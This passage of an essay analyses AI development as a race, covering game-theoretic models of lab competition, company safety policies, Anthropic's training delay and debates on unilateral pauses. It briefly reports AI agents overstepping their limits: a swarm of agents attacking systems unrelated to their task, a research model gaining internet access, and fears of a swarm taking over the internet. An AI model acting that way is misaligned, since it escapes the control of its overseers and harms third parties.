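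Rivals could also respond by speeding up. When one lab slows a little, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But a contest between fewer serious competitors is closer, so each month of head start adds more to a lab's chance of winning. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight times. With two labs, a small slowdown by one always makes the other slow down too.

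Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so if one lab slowed down slightly, the others would not respond. Whether speed is a strategic complement or a substitute depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. The restraint also would not last if it were only a promise, because a lab at the common pace would gain by speeding up again.

### The number of competitors

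In Gan's main calculation, the race speeds up as the number of labs grows, as the table shows, because each lab has more rivals to take business from. Each lab is also responsible for a smaller share of the total danger, so it ignores more of the harm it does. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

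*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption about resources. Gan assumes that every new lab brings its own computing power, so total resources grow with the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead divide a fixed pool among the competitors and find, according to Gan's summary, that splitting the industry into more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Competition policy usually aims for more firms, and a shared hazard is a reason for caution about that aim. But merging the labs would bring back the concentration of power that worries Katzke and Futerman.

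Sharing the results could help without a merger. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real labs publish late and keep much of their research private. Anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race". The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but they see no such endpoint in AI. Knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable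 model four months later. Competitors also copy a model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A lead that soon disappears is worth less, so *W* is smaller in the essay's model. If disaster means a loss of 90 and winning a gain of 2 instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below about 2 per cent. Without a final winner, rivals can also retaliate later, so Ash's argument that the first betrayal settles everything no longer holds. A second or third uncontrolled AI could then be as dangerous as the first, in which case following a reckless rival may be worse than letting it go ahead.

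But to be decisive, a lead only has to last long enough to use, as with the hydrogen bomb. If AI began to improve itself quickly, even a delay of four months, like DeepSeek's, might be too long. Arbel and Tokson reply that improvements usually get harder to find, and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader while others caught up. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. A country with far more computing power might keep its lead in the same way, even if all its ideas leaked.

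They also worry that talk of a race helps to create one by feeding the security dilemma. Such talk, like lessons in distrust, matters in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 per cent risk of disaster, each government needs to be at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will abstain in order to abstain itself, and officials who keep announcing that the rival is racing could easily push its confidence below that threshold.

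Governments also have choices that most of these models leave out. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It could, for instance, develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Such preparations might also make restraint easier. If they removed all the harm from losing to a rival that kept control of its AI, the 44 per cent would fall to 29.

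## What AI companies have done, and whether one should stop alone

Several leading AI companies have written the case for following a rival into their own safety policies. These policies set out the safeguards a company will use once its models can do certain dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, three companies also reserved the right to do less if their competitors did:

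- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) considered what would happen if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".
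- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a footnote about a rival that reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised that it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) warned that the company might not adopt its own protocols unless others "across the field adopt similar protocols".

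OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival doesn't prevent its safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10. If a rival releases a comparable system with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI can drop to 4, provided it judges that the overall risk hardly changes. If the rival then drops to 1, OpenAI can drop to 2. OpenAI remains more protective than the rival throughout, but how far it can lower its safeguards depends on the least careful company.

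Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. Under earlier versions, it had committed to stop training a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised a delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

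### Calls to slow down

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

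He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. The United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do without slowing down.

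Within hours, the chief executives of several rivals backed the essay, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The rivals' support was what economists call cheap talk, because it bound none of them. But if they meant it, they were telling one another that they would prefer mutual restraint to a race, as players do in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma but not in deadlock.

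OpenAI paused some work around this time because of its own safety problems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This second pause began eight days after Amodei's essay, but OpenAI attributed it to the incident. Anthropic announced no matching pause at the time.

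On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It reportedly covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The journalist Zachary Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The reported terms don't limit how fast a company may develop AI or how much computing power it may use.

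A company that feared losing ground by pausing therefore had the same reason to fear it the day after the accord.

The American government's main argument against slowing down is competition with China. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", compared the contest to the race to the Moon. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China. But he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the rivalry has not prevented all cooperation.

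His own figures show how hard it would be to slow down without China. He wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown that long would use up the lead unless export controls held China back or China agreed to slow down too.

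### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

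Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. It could still use the model for safety and security work during those days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Parekh lists further steps, including pausing the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

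Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project's forecasters support the 14-day wait and the other steps, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that by their model's estimate, the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so when pretraining starts, the company can use what it has learned in the meantime.

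The project expects more from waiting periods if companies keep to them while AI is speeding up its own development:

| Waiting period before a new model can help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The second row also rests on the generous assumptions that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model.

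The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14 days hardly matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that model by 84 days. Lifland's estimate is lower, at about four weeks, partly because he does not assume that progress stops during a wait.

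Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. If two companies are a month apart, a six-week delay can change which of them releases the better model without doing much to postpone the day when someone has a dangerous one. Anthropic may therefore have given up something valuable to itself and improved safety very little.

Anthropic may not have given up much, either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and a commenter asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's plans could settle the question, and Amodei describes them as the key to checking any promise to slow down.

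### Whether rivals slowed down or gained

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how rivals responded to the delay. The six weeks run into January, and Anthropic made the delay public only on 30 November. A competitor that didn't know about it before then could not have slowed down in response. Companies also keep their training schedules secret, so a rival could have gained several weeks on Anthropic without anyone noticing until its next release.

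We can't learn much more from the earlier pauses. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, so its pause is weak evidence of whether it would slow down to match a careful competitor. Any ground Anthropic gained during those 11 days was too small to separate from the other things that affect when a model is ready.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. Shares move for many reasons, and investors may have expected the delay to cost little. But for the argument's fourth premise to hold, six weeks of restraint would have to ruin the company, and investors evidently did not think it would.

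Amodei believes that careful companies can lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Restraint is then a strategic complement, because one company's safety work gives the others more reason to do their own.

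The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, but a critic accepts some of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, though its strategy as a whole is deeply flawed. Competition for recruits also explains the spread of some practices better than others. A rival can easily copy a safety test and become more attractive to researchers, but it might lose its lead if it copies a six-week delay.

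Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race harder as well as to adopt better safety practices, and he thinks those practices are still far from good enough to justify the race.

### The case against stopping alone

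Some people think Anthropic and its rivals should stop. Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and criticised it in *Against SURA* (2026). As he defines it, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the others to carry on. SURA also requires the company's worried employees to resign, even if they work on safety, and a worried country to ban or heavily restrict AI development, even if other countries keep racing.

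Alexander would prefer everyone to stop together, with governments taking part. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause, "Plan A", would be best but probably won't happen. Most of the futures that go well will then depend on "Plan C", in which AI companies keep developing AI and the most careful of them do what they can. Plan C is much less likely to work if those careful companies have closed and their best people have resigned, so SURA gambles on Plan A by undermining Plan C.

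Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets out what Plan C would involve:

1. The careful companies race to build as large a lead as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

The plan needs a lead long enough to do the safety work. CA23 thinks Anthropic is heading for a lead of less than a month. The AI Futures Project thinks safe superintelligence is many years away. If so, even a one-year lead would be much too short.

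Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause will probably fail and calls this Alexander's best point. But he distinguishes the effect of everyone following SURA's advice from the effect of one more person following it. Closing every careful company might be a disaster, but a few prominent resignations could alarm the public and politicians while leaving the companies well able to carry on with Plan C. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help both plans on balance, although he isn't certain.

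Both sides are betting on how others will respond. One reader who commented on the training delay suggested supposing an 80 per cent chance that things go well if a careful company builds superintelligence first, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then look like a bad bet, but this leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to stop.

Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if the careful company keeps going, *b* the chance if it stops and the others continue, and *g* the chance if its example leads to a general pause. Stopping is better if the chance that others follow is greater than

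(*a* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

The table uses the reader's figures in the first row and invented ones elsewhere:

| Good outcome if the company continues | If it stops alone | If everyone pauses | Chance of a general pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 90% | 67% |
| 80% | 75% | 90% | 33% |
| 20% | 15% | 90% | 7% |

Before recommending that the careful company stop, someone who thinks it makes a large difference needs strong evidence that others will follow, while someone who thinks the race will probably end in disaster whoever wins needs hardly any. So Alexander and Häggström could agree about how companies respond to one another and still give opposite advice.

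A company could also do better by keeping its lead now and pausing later, if a month's pause is more useful when the models are nearly dangerous. But it is hard to know when that moment has come, especially for a company that loses money and staff by saying so. Stopping early can also give governments time to negotiate, which a pause in the last month could not.

### A pause that ends if nobody joins

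In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would move the researchers to alignment and product work instead of laying them off. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

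With the reader's figures, a permanent stop is worthwhile only if there is at least a 67 per cent chance that others will follow, because failure lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 60 per cent. If a failed temporary pause lowers it only to 78 per cent, a 17 per cent chance that others will follow is enough to justify the pause.

It also gives rivals a different incentive. If a company closes for good, a competitor that wants to win can carry on without it. If the company will return unless others stop too, a competitor that continues gains only a few months before it faces the same race again. That may be enough to persuade a rival that would rather see everyone stop, but it won't persuade one that wants to win, so the company must be able to withstand losing those months.

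Irving argues that the company should define the pause itself, because it knows which of its teams and projects improve capabilities and doesn't need to negotiate a definition that suits every competitor. It could revise the definition later to fit what other companies and countries do.

But Irving denies that a conditional pause is always easier to get than an unconditional one. The company has to decide whether others have joined, and the evidence will usually be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI's 11 days in September or a rival's 14-day wait would have counted. Irving argues that companies rarely base large decisions on such evidence, so it may be simpler to persuade one to stop than to persuade it to stop, watch its rivals and start again.

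The AI Futures Project recommends a similar plan for the United States as a whole. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

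Unlike a single company, a government can stop all domestic competitors at once, so none loses ground to another. But it would have to be willing to restart, and a government that had told the public that AI might kill everyone could find this difficult. If the Chinese government expected that the Americans would never restart, it might keep developing AI while the negotiations dragged on.

### What every racer says

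Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects more to the morals of Plan C than to the forecasts behind it. He compares Alexander's careful, regretful essay with a blunt message from an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. Buterin thinks both writers are arguing that AI is dangerous and that their side, as the good people, should therefore build it quickly, before the bad people do.

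Buterin tests the plan with an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Buterin argues that racing to win is also symmetric, since a reckless company or a government that wants to rule the world can follow that plan just as well as a careful company.

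If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three will race even if none is selfish. The parable of the tribes needed at least one tribe that wanted conquest, but companies that all want to prevent a disaster will race if each trusts itself more than the others. Since all three make the same claim, an outsider can't use it to decide which one to support.

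A company that claims to be safer than the others may still be right, and people can look for evidence that doesn't depend on what it says about itself, such as what it has given up or what outside evaluators find. Buterin's objection is strongest when a company asks others to accept its good intentions as the reason to let it go faster.

Alexander replied that he did not see why the better side should surrender if every attempt at a mutual pause failed. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his comparisons. Alexander hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he wants nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, though he thinks both American parties lie.

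Pace answers with comparisons in which the rescuer is also dangerous. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has managed to stop the cartels should reward the second group or arrest its members too.

In Alexander's example, a citizen decides which side to support when nobody can stop the fight, while in Pace's, the decision belongs to a government that can stop both sides. That government can impose a common rule, so it doesn't need to pick the lesser evil. Alexander could agree with Pace about what governments should do and still think Anthropic should keep going until they do it.

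A careful company might also lose control of its own AI, whereas the Ukrainian army does not risk destroying Ukraine and everyone else by defending it. If each company that joins the race adds a separate chance of catastrophe, joining in self-defense is more dangerous than Alexander's comparisons suggest.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

An old excuse for taking part in something harmful underlies these disputes. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People who say this may mean either that their own contribution is too small to matter or that somebody else would take their place.

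Glover answers the claim about small contributions with a story. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one person's meal. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that we should count tiny harms as fractions of the total, even when nobody could notice one of them alone.

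The same reply applies to Anthropic's footnote about lowering its safeguards because its own share of the added risk "would be small." If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, each can call its share small, but together they add about 10 percentage points.

The claim about replacement is harder to answer. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villager still loses the meal. Glover concedes that someone who judges actions only by their results may sometimes have to accept this excuse. But he thinks people accept it too easily, because they overlook side effects such as the example they set for others.

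Refusal often changes the outcome, but only partly. An engineer's replacement may be a little slower. A company's rivals may take over its customers without being able to replace its research. In Gan's model, a limit adopted by one lab achieved about a quarter of what it would have achieved if it had bound all three. But the replacement may also be worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. George might slow the work down if he took the job, and the case for a careful company continuing its work is very similar.

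The excuse can also hold for each person individually but not for the group. Suppose only three companies can build a dangerous AI, and each would build it even if the others refused. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, but if all three refused, nobody would build it. Each company's excuse depends on the others being willing to build the AI, so a common rule against building it would remove all three excuses.

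Taking part can be wrong even if refusing would change nothing. Parfit gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether he died, but both acted wrongly, because together they killed him. Similarly, a company that helps cause a catastrophe isn't excused by the fact that its rival would have caused it anyway.

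Häggström concludes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. Mowshowitz does not think that morality consists only of rules, but he agrees that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong in itself. On this view, the chance that a rival will follow has no bearing on whether a company is right to continue.

Glover discusses a similar view held by the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that an ordinary person could let a lie come into the world, but "not through me". The danger is that someone who holds this view may care more about avoiding wrongdoing themselves than about protecting other people. If George could secretly ruin the weapons programme by joining it, more people would die if he refused. A defender of Anthropic can make the same argument about a company that might prevent a catastrophe.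 But this defence depends on the company really being able to prevent it, and George's good intentions would not excuse him if he ended up building better weapons.

Refusing can also have effects nobody foresees. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, the other scientists finished the bomb without him. But he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.
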